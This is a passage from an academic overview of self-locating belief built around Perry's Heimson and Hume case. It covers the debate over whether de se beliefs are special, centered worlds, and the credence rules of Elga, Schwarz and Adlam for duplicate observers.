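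2. Oscar is right and Twin Oscar is wrong, because XYZ contains no hydrogen.
3. They live on different planets but in the same possible world, so what they believe cannot be a proposition.

Neither man is thinking about who he is. If the argument works, it seems to work for beliefs about water as well as beliefs about oneself.

An internalist can reply that these beliefs are really *de se*. Oscar might express his by saying that the colourless liquid in the lakes on *my* planet contains hydrogen, and Lewis's account of beliefs about particular things suggests that Lewis would have welcomed this reply. His argument would then be about beliefs *de se*, but many more beliefs would count as *de se* than we had supposed. Ninan allows the reply, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects the premise that people whose heads match believe alike. He also thinks it would be odd if the widely held view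 that beliefs *de se* raise a special problem rested on a much less popular view about content.

We can drop the claim that people whose heads match must have the same objects of belief, and use the weaker premise that Hume and Heimson share something that helps explain what they do. Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum put the argument roughly this way in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-locating beliefs. What Hume and Heimson share is not belief in a proposition, since then both would be right or both wrong. So a theory that describes people only by the propositions they believe leaves out something important.

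Externalists can accept this argument, but it does not establish Lewis's conclusion, because what is missing could be one of Perry's belief states rather than an object of belief. The argument is also not specific to beliefs *de se*. Oscar and Twin Oscar both go to the tap when they are thirsty, so they too share something that explains their behaviour.

### Superman in the supermarket

The sceptics have a more direct argument that beliefs *de se* are nothing special. In a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Understanding 'I'*, Cappelen and Dever trace the criticism of Perry and Lewis back to Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). Millikan argued that the relations to the world we must take into account to act are not, in general, like the relation between an indexical and its referent. She imagined creatures who each have a private name for themselves, which they use whenever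 they think about themselves as themselves. One of them, John, thinks "JP is hungry" where we would think "I am hungry", and his language has no word whose reference changes from speaker to speaker.

Egan and Titelbaum accept that such creatures might exist. They reply that John still has beliefs *de se*, and that the example shows only that he can have them without indexicals.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), argued that the famous cases are ordinary *Frege puzzles*, in which someone thinks of one thing in two ways without realising that it is the same thing. They retold the story of the messy shopper without the "I". A shopper believes that Clark Kent is making a mess, and she is looking for him to tell him so. She keeps passing Superman. When she realises that Superman is Clark Kent, and so comes to believe that Superman is making a mess, she stops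 searching and tells him to clean up.

Her new belief explains her change of behaviour just as Perry's explains his. Cappelen and Dever conclude that "I" is only one of many expressions we cannot freely replace with others when we explain what people do. Ofra Magidor similarly denies, in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), that beliefs *de se* require any special change to our general account of belief. Morgan (2023) illustrates the sceptics' position with the category of mammals native to Wyoming or France. These animals share important features, but only those that all mammals share.

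Egan and Titelbaum grant that this might work against Lewis's proposal to change the objects of belief, since a theory that solves Frege's puzzles might handle the messy shopper too. But they deny that it removes the category of beliefs *de se*. If people believe propositions under *guises*, or ways of thinking of the things concerned, then Perry's new belief when he realises that he is the messy shopper involves a first-person guise. We would still have to recognise this guise as different in kind from descriptive guises, such as "the shopper with the torn sack", and from the guise of "that man". This reply defends something like Perry's view, possibly at the expense of Lewis's.

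The Superman story also bears on only some of the evidence. Egan and Titelbaum distinguish three kinds of argument. In *arguments from ignorance*, someone believes every relevant proposition but still has something to learn, like Lewis's two gods. In *arguments from difference*, people believe the same relevant propositions but behave differently, like Perry's hikers when the bear attacks. The argument about what Hume and Heimson share is of the third kind, an *argument from sameness*.

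Arguments from sameness don't require someone who is deluded. They can also use the well-informed residents of Kennebunkport, who are all ready to say "I am in Kennebunkport" and to behave accordingly. The arguments apply to desires as well as beliefs. If Hume and Heimson both want to have written the *Treatise*, only Hume's desire is satisfied, so they cannot both want the same proposition to be true.

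In the Superman story, one shopper thinks of one man in two ways, whereas in Heimson's case, two people think of two different men in the same way. De Ponte reports in *Demystifying the Myth* (2022) that Perry now calls cases like Heimson's "Type A", where people do different things in the same way, and cases like the messy shopper's "Type B", where they do the same thing in different ways. De Ponte argues that only Type B cases have counterparts among Frege's puzzles, and criticizes Cappelen and Dever for setting Heimson aside as irrelevant.

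The sceptics could still compare Heimson and Hume to Oscar and Twin Oscar, who also think of different things in what is, from the inside, the same way. But Oscar and Twin Oscar have different beliefs because different substances surround them, so if Twin Oscar had grown up on Earth, he would have had Oscar's beliefs about water. By contrast, Heimson's "I" would still have referred to Heimson even if he had grown up in Hume's house, speaking Hume's language and reading Hume's books. So we need Perry's distinction between the state a believer is in and what he believes even to describe two people who share the same surroundings.

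### Perry's replies

Perry (2020) answered the sceptics in a book, *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, with separate chapters on Hume and Heimson, Kripke, and Lewis's theory. He argued that many of their criticisms confuse opacity with cognitive significance. A context is *opaque* if exchanging two expressions for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. As de Ponte explains, Perry never claimed that replacing "I" could do this. If he says "I am making a mess" and the sentence is true, it stays true when we replace "I" with "John Perry". But its *cognitive significance* may change, including what the sentence can explain about his behaviour.

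De Ponte adds that Perry never meant indexicals to be the explanation. They occur in the examples Perry wants to explain, and he explains those examples by distinguishing belief states from what people believe. De Ponte suspects that Cappelen and Dever, after setting aside cases like Heimson's, mistook Perry's ways of believing for part of what people believe.

A later paper, *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry 2023), illustrates the point with animals. Two chickens each see a kernel of corn, walk forward and peck, and each feeds itself. They are in the same kind of state, and neither needs a word or idea that means "I". Perry calls this feature of perception and action *efficiency*. His human example is Elwood Fritchey, a soldier with amnesia who cannot tell which name on a list is his. Elwood still knows that he is hungry and whose mouth to put the food in. Perry calls this *primitive self-knowledge*.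 Most of us also learn about ourselves from records and other people, in the same ways that we learn about anyone else.

Heimson's delusion fits this view well. He knows as surely as Hume does whose hand is holding the pen, but he also believes that Hume's biography is his own.

Perry's book also proposes a reading of Lewis that brings their views closer together. On this reading, to self-ascribe a property is to be in a belief state whose causal role the property captures. Lewis's shared object would then be a way of describing the belief state that Perry had said Heimson and Hume shared. De Ponte finds the reading plausible but points out that it implies that not all beliefs are *de se*, while Lewis explicitly said that they all are.

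### Where Ninan thinks the sceptics go wrong

Ninan looks for a problem that beliefs *de se* raise and other beliefs don't, and that does not depend on internalism. He finds it in two jobs that philosophers commonly give to the objects of belief and desire:

- *Agreement:* two people agree on something by holding certain beliefs if and only if those beliefs have the same object. A similar rule covers agreement about how we would like things to be.
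- *Explanation:* if someone's beliefs and desires explain an action, anyone else with the same beliefs and desires will act in the same way, other things being equal.

Perry's hikers show that the objects of belief and desire cannot satisfy both Agreement and Explanation. The hikers agree that one of them is in danger and will be mauled unless he curls up, and both want him to survive. Agreement implies that their beliefs and desires have the same objects. Explanation then implies that both should curl up, but only the one in danger does.

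Cappelen and Dever answer that other things are not equal. Only the endangered hiker can perform the action *that this hiker curls up*, so his companion's failure to perform it needs no special explanation. Ninan replies that both of them can also perform the plain action of curling up. His reply works for Heimson too. When Hume and Heimson both step forward to meet a visitor, we want to know why they do the same thing.

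Ninan finds no such conflict when neither belief is *de se*. If you and I both believe that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira, and we both want to visit his grave, we will both look for a route there.

The Heimson case shows the conflict in both directions. Heimson's wife, like the psychiatrist, agrees with him but doesn't behave as he does, while Hume behaves like Heimson without agreeing with him. The wife's example weakened Lewis's first argument, but here it helps show what is special about her husband's belief.

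Ninan also uses Explanation to show why the main theories take the forms they do. If the object of a belief has to explain action, then three claims about Hume's belief that he wrote the *Treatise* cannot all be true:

1. Anyone who believes what Hume believes thereby believes that he himself wrote the *Treatise*.
2. Other people, including Heimson, can believe what Hume believes.
3. What Hume believes has the same truth value for everyone.

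Frege's doctrine of private thoughts conflicts with the second claim, and Lewis rejects the third. Perry gives each belief two objects, one to explain action and one to explain agreement.

Ninan doubts that Perry's account gets agreement quite right either. His example adapts easily to Heimson, who thinks that Heimson is somebody else. Suppose Heimson believes that he himself is in danger and that Heimson is safe. A stranger who doesn't know his name believes that this man is safe and that Heimson is in danger. Both believe the pair of Heimson and being in danger, so Perry's account seems to count them as agreeing. Yet if they talked, they would soon contradict each other.

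### Telling a visitor that you are Hume

On the simple *package-delivery model* of communication, I put my belief into words and you come to have the same belief. This works well enough for the belief that Hume wrote the *Treatise*. But if Hume tells a visitor "I am David Hume" and the visitor comes to believe exactly what Hume believes, then on Lewis's theory the visitor self-ascribes the property of being Hume, and so makes the same mistake as Heimson.

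Frege had a different difficulty, since he held that nobody else could grasp Hume's private thought. Kripke suggests defending Frege on the grounds that the visitor knows from his own case how everybody uses "I", so he can understand Hume's statement without grasping its private sense. On Lewis's theory, the visitor *can* believe what Hume believes, but he shouldn't. Lewis therefore cannot explain successful communication simply as sharing an object of belief.

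The usual remedy is *recentering*, one of several that Egan and Titelbaum describe. The hearer doesn't adopt the speaker's belief, but forms a different belief that reflects how he and the speaker are related. Hume self-ascribes being Hume, and the visitor self-ascribes listening to Hume. Some philosophers represent both beliefs together by marking a position for each person in the conversation:

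The set consists of all ⟨w, t, ⟨a, b⟩⟩ such that, in world w at time t, a is speaking to b and a is Hume.

Hume correctly takes himself to be in position a, and the visitor correctly takes himself to be in position b. If Heimson says the same words to a trusting visitor, both are mistaken. The drawback is that Lewis needs a rule connecting two different beliefs, whereas the package-delivery model involves only one belief.

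Another remedy, *decentering*, keeps the package-delivery model but lets people deliver only propositions, from which each person works out what follows for himself. This requires a suitable proposition for every belief *de se*. For "I am David Hume", it would have to be something like the proposition that the man at a certain desk at a certain time is Hume, because the visitor already believed that Hume is Hume. A third approach, *restriction*, allows people to share a belief *de se* only when it is likely to be true of all of them, which permits "We are in Amsterdam" but not "I am David Hume".

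Perry has less trouble with "I wrote the *Treatise*", because the visitor can come to believe the same thought as Hume, which consists of Hume and the property of having written the book. But "I am David Hume" is difficult for Perry too. The corresponding thought consists of Hume and the property of being Hume, and the visitor already believed it before he knocked on the door. The visitor instead gains a new belief state, which he might express by saying "This man is Hume". Hume is not in that state, so Perry also has to explain how one person's belief state can lead to a different one in someone else.

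## How does the case bear on reasoning about which observer one is?

Heimson is certain that he is Hume, but a person can also be unsure who, where or when they are. We can then ask how confident they should be in each possibility. Philosophers measure confidence by *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A person's credences must add up to 1 across some set of possibilities, and Heimson's case helps show what those possibilities should be.

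### Centered worlds

A *centered world* is a possible world with a believer's position marked in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a triple ⟨w, t, i⟩ of a world, a time and an individual. A set of these triples can do the work of a property. For any property F, the matching set is:

{⟨w, t, i⟩ : individual i has F at time t in world w}

Lewis can describe what Hume and Heimson both believe as the set of triples whose individual is Hume, instead of as the property of being Hume. This set contains the actual world centered on Hume but not the actual world centered on Heimson. The set for a proposition, by contrast, contains either all the triples that share a world or none of them.

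Lewis found an earlier version of the idea in the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. Some possible world contains two similar cats, one on the roof and one in the dog's jaws, so that world seems to be both what the cat wants and what it fears. To solve this, Quine proposed marking a point in space and time, at the centre of the cat's pineal gland. The cat then wants the worlds centred on a cat on a roof. Quine did not adopt this theory in the end. Lewis suggested marking an inhabitant instead of a point, in case two cats could occupy the same place at once.

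The triple includes a time because people can know who they are without knowing when they are. Lewis's example is an insomniac who knows that he is lying awake on the night of February 13–14, 1978, and still wonders at 3:49 a.m. what time it is.

Lewis thought that decision theory would change "very little" if we spread credences over centered worlds. We would still act on the credence and *utility* of each possibility, where utility is a number for how good it would be. In his example, Rudolf Lingens, the amnesiac lost in a library, has worked out that he is one of two such people. One is on the sixth floor of the Stanford library and has to go down to get out. The other is in the lower stacks of Widener, 3,000 miles away, and has to go up.

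Each amnesiac may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and in each of them Lingens may be either man, so he has eight cases to consider. If both men go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one at Widener doesn't. Lingens hopes to be the man at Stanford, but no proposition distinguishes the two cases, because both belong to the same world. He can distinguish them by assigning credences to centered worlds. If his credence that he is at Stanford is 0.7, he should assign probability 0.7 to getting out by going down.

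### Being wrong and not knowing

Lingens doesn't know who he is. Heimson has a definite opinion about who he is, and it is false.

Lewis's two gods are an even purer case of ignorance about who one is, because they know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. If one of them found out that he was on the tallest mountain, he would still learn something.

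Some philosophers reply that there is a second world, exactly like the first except that the gods have traded places, and that each god's ignorance is about which of these worlds is actual. Lewis answered that we can suppose the gods know this too. Each god could still wonder which of the two mountains in the actual world he was on.

Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher who uses possible worlds to describe belief, holds that ignorance of one's own position is always ignorance of what the world is like. *Stalnaker on self-location II*, a critical blog post, explains that on this view someone who doesn't know what day it is can wonder about *this very thought*, and a world where this thought occurs on Monday differs from one where it occurs on Tuesday. The post objects that the view seems wrong because it implies that, on the supposition that the world is a certain way, even a person with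 no evidence at all would know exactly where he was.

Lingens and the gods lack knowledge, but they need not believe anything false. Heimson's case adds two inhabitants of one world who share a belief that is true for one and false for the other. So we have to judge the accuracy of such a belief separately for each observer. If Hume and Heimson each have a credence of 0.9 in "I am Hume", Hume's credence is close to the truth and Heimson's is far from it. That credence has no single accuracy in their world unless we first decide how much weight to give each man.

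### A coin toss with Hume and Heimson

Perry's story can be modified so that a fair coin determines who exists. If it lands heads, only Hume exists. If it lands tails, Hume exists along with a Heimson whose experience matches his exactly, down to apparent memories of writing the *Treatise*. Someone alone in a study knows all this, but doesn't know how the coin landed. He could be Hume after heads, Hume after tails, or Heimson after tails, and two simple rules give him different credences. The first rule assigns each world the probability the coin gives it, then divides that probability equally among the world's observers. The second gives all three possibilities equal credence.

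| | Divide each world's share | Weight every observer equally |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and I am Hume | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and I am Hume | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and I am Heimson | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, after learning "I am Hume" | 2/3 | 1/2 |

To get the last row, we remove the possibility that he is Heimson and rescale the other two to add up to 1. On the first rule, the probability of heads becomes 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. On the second, it becomes 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2. Learning only that Hume exists would not have changed the probability of heads on either rule, because Hume exists however the coin lands. So "I am Hume" can be evidence about the coin when "Hume exists" is not, and we need centered worlds to describe the difference.

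Each rule looks less sensible when the numbers are larger. Suppose tails produces a million matching Heimsons. Under the second rule, the man in the study starts out almost certain that the coin landed tails, merely because tails would produce more observers. Under the first rule, he starts with a probability of 1/2 for each outcome, but when he learns that he is Hume, he becomes almost certain that a fair coin landed heads.

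Heimson's case gives us a reason to attach credences to something finer than propositions, but both rules do that, so the case does not settle which rule to choose. Adopting a different theory of belief does not help either. Perry could attach the same credences to the belief state that the man would express with "I am Hume". Stalnaker could replace the tails world with two worlds, one where this very thought is Hume's and one where it is Heimson's. Both would still have to decide how much credence to give each possibility.

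### Indifference between matching observers

The best-known principle for dividing credence within a world comes from the philosopher Adam Elga. In his example, Dr. Evil receives a credible message that someone has made a duplicate of him in a subjectively identical state. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should be equally confident of being Dr. Evil and of being the duplicate. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, state the general principle that if you are confident your world contains several individuals in states subjectively indistinguishable from yours, you should give equal credence to being each of them.

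Both rules in the coin example are consistent with this principle, since each treats the two tails positions alike. But the principle gives no way to compare observers in different worlds. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes this point about the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has the same structure with days in place of people. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. Indifference makes the two tails awakenings equally likely, but it does not by itself give all three awakenings a credence of 1/3. Elga reached 1/3 with a further premise, that Beauty should give heads a credence of 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday. In our example, the matching premise is that the man should give heads a credence of 1/2 if he learns that he is Hume. Anyone who finds the answer 2/3 more plausible will reject that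 premise.

Elga also had an argument for indifference itself, which Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, sets out in order to criticise it. Al and a duplicate, Dup, go to sleep while someone tosses a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Both wake up, neither knowing which of the two he is. Compare a second case in which only one of them wakes, Al after heads and Dup after tails. Whoever wakes in this case should clearly have a credence of 10% in heads. Elga inferred that, in the original case, the credence in heads should also be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am Dup. Let a be the credence in being Al, and assume that the toss is irrelevant to who one is. Then:

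0.1a ÷ (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1

The only solution is a = 1/2, which is what indifference requires.

None of this implies that the original Hume should have doubted who he was. He had no reason to think that Heimson existed. More importantly, two people can have the same beliefs without having the same evidence. Lewis imagined that Heimson matched Hume only in what is relevant to belief. A madman may be certain that he is Hume even while he looks at letters addressed to Heimson. He and Hume would share the belief "I am Hume", but their experiences would differ, so Elga's principle would not apply to them.

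Even if Heimson and Hume have matching experiences, their evidence may differ. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) separates two assumptions. According to *moderate internalism*, if two positions in a world are internally alike, your evidence is compatible with both or with neither. According to *self-locating indifference*, if your evidence is compatible with two positions in the same world, it makes them equally probable. Schwarz explains that Timothy Williamson thinks an ordinary person's evidence rules out being a brain in a vat, even though a brain in a vat could have the same experiences. Someone who extends this view to duplicates in one world could say that Hume's evidence includes having written the *Treatise*, while Heimson's includes only seeming to have written it.

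Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also objects to the second assumption. He argues that principles of indifference normally involve confusing uncertainty with risk. We face risk when we know the odds, as with a fair coin. A person who has no idea which of two duplicates he is doesn't know any odds, and to assign a credence of exactly 1/2 is to treat him as if he did.

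### Beliefs that go out of date

Lewis's "very little" turned out to be too optimistic, as he later acknowledged in a footnote, because it overlooked how credences should change over time. The standard rule is *conditionalization*. After learning E, your new credence in A should be your old credence in A on the supposition of E:

new credence in A = old credence in (A and E) ÷ old credence in E

Conditionalization works when someone discovers a fact about himself that was true all along. The man in the study can conditionalize on "I am Hume", as in the table. But it fails when the truth of a belief changes over time. Egan and Titelbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, use Perry's example of the noon meeting. At 11:30 a professor is certain that it is not yet noon. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so he would still be certain of this at noon and miss his meeting. Similarly,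 if Rip Van Winkle fell asleep certain that it was 1803, he could never learn that it no longer was. Richard Jeffrey's rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, has the same defect.

Egan and Titelbaum compare the problem to communication, with your earlier self as the speaker and your later self as the hearer. The three remedies for communication then have counterparts here:

- *Recentering* adjusts each belief for the passage of time. Namjoong Kim proposed that your credence on Thursday that it rained yesterday should line up with your credence on Wednesday that it was raining that day.
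- *Decentering* first updates credences in propositions, such as that it rains on Wednesday, and then works out where you are.
- *Restriction* carries forward only those beliefs whose truth value you are sure has not changed, with extra conditions to check that they contain all the relevant information.

These repairs can give different credences even for the coin. *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books*, another blog post, describes a two-step decentering rule. You conditionalize on the strongest proposition that your new evidence entails, then move the center of each remaining world to the place where that evidence is true. If the man in the study starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads and learns "I am Hume", the relevant proposition is only that Hume exists. That rules out neither world, so his credence in heads stays at 1/2, whereas conditionalizing on "I am Hume" itself would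 have raised it to 2/3. The post argues against this rule on the grounds that a person who follows it can accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss (a *Dutch book*).

Christopher Meacham and Schwarz independently proposed a different replacement. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz reports that their proposal avoids such bets and maximises expected accuracy under the usual idealised conditions, but he doubts that he and Meacham have convinced anyone.

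In his 2025 paper, Schwarz argues that your past can also affect who you should think you are. Suppose that on Monday, confident that you are an ordinary person, you begin building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat, and on Friday you switch it on. Suppose also that your evidence then no longer favours being the person over being the brain. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident anyway, because you have learned nothing that you would have considered relevant on Monday. If he is right, a Hume who was sure of his identity before a matching Heimson appeared could remain sure of it, even if his evidence were neutral between being Hume and being Heimson.

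### Adlam's objection

Adlam argues that for some of these credences, no assignment is rationally compelling. Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. One is *superficially self-locating* uncertainty, such as wondering what time it is when you wake without an alarm. The possible answers belong to different worlds, because you wake at only one time in each. A biological process determined when you woke, so your credences should reflect what you know about that process.

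*Pure* self-locating uncertainty concerns one's position in a single world. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam imagines that you go to sleep and wake as one of seven duplicates, each with hair dyed a different colour of the rainbow. Your original body is gone, and you haven't looked in a mirror. All seven duplicates exist, and no process placed *you* in one of them. In the coin example, uncertainty about whether the coin landed heads or tails is ordinary, while uncertainty about whether one is Hume or Heimson, given tails, is pure.

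Adlam adapts a case to test whether practical success could favour some credences over others. Five copies of a person receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and food in proportion to their numbers. On waking, each bets on her own number. They should all bet on 1 if they want as many copies as possible to win, but on 10 if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass. Their choice of goal settles their credences without any further fact about the world, so Adlam concludes that these credences merely express how much they care about each copy.

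We can see the same thing with accuracy. Suppose that the coin landed tails, and that Hume and Heimson, who reason alike, share a credence x in "I am Hume". Measure each man's error by the square of its distance from the truth, and give Hume's error a weight of c and Heimson's a weight of 1 − c. The total error is:

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x²

This is smallest when x = c. If the two men count equally, the best credence is 1/2, and if only Hume counts, it is 1. Adlam allows that we might have an epistemic duty to count everyone, but then some principle of rationality has to establish it.

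Adlam uses Bertrand's paradox to challenge the obvious candidate, indifference. The probabilities that indifference gives depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide the results of rolling a die into "one" and "not one", indifference gives "one" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/6. With dice, we can find the right division by studying how someone throws them. In a pure case there is no such process to study, so we can't settle in this way whether to give equal credence to each conscious observer or to each kilogram of observer.

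In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes defends a principle that fixes the division in advance, with one possibility for each maximally specific position. He argues that the usual reasons for favouring one hypothesis over another, such as simplicity, are missing here. Adlam replies that we could just as easily adopt a principle that every die has six equally likely faces, which would be false of loaded dice. She adds that if no reason could favour one position over another, no reason could favour one way of dividing up the positions either.

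She also rejects Elga's argument about Al and Dup. She denies that the 10% credence has to carry over, because waking only one of them turns pure uncertainty into superficial uncertainty. This reply relies partly on her own conclusion, since she says that the conditional credence in the original case has no fixed value if pure credences are unconstrained. It shows that her view is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who already finds Elga's comparison convincing.

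Suppose that the man in the coin example assigns a fraction f of his credence in tails to being Hume. If he starts at 1/2 for heads and conditionalizes on "I am Hume", his credence in heads becomes 1 ÷ (1 + f). On Adlam's view, he may choose any f from 0 to 1, so he could end up with any credence in heads from 1/2 to 1. Adlam wants to protect ordinary credences from this arbitrariness, and recommends keeping them separate from self-locating ones. On this approach, purely self-locating information should not change our credences about which world is actual, so heads would stay at 1/2.

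If she is right, a Heimson who knew that he had a perfect match could be certain that he was Hume and be wrong without being irrational. Many philosophers will think this counts against her view. The disagreement is largely about whether equal evidence is enough to require equal credence, or whether some process must first select an outcome. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that a process is needed, using the example of a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles isn't a probability of anything until someone picks a marble. By the same reasoning, half of the observers in the tails world are Hume, but that fraction isn't a probability because nobody has picked an observer.

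Indifference still has many supporters. Schwarz described it in 2025 as widely accepted, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* argues independently for Elga's answer of 1/3 to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Others doubt it for reasons unlike Adlam's. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) explores rejecting it because of its implications for *Boltzmann brains*, short-lived brains that form by chance with experiences like ours. If our evidence seemed to support a theory on which such brains are common, indifference would require us to reject the theory or conclude that we were probably hallucinating on a massive scale. We could avoid this by holding that one should think it more likely that one is an ordinary person than a deceived duplicate in the same world. Adlam would permit either this preference or its opposite.
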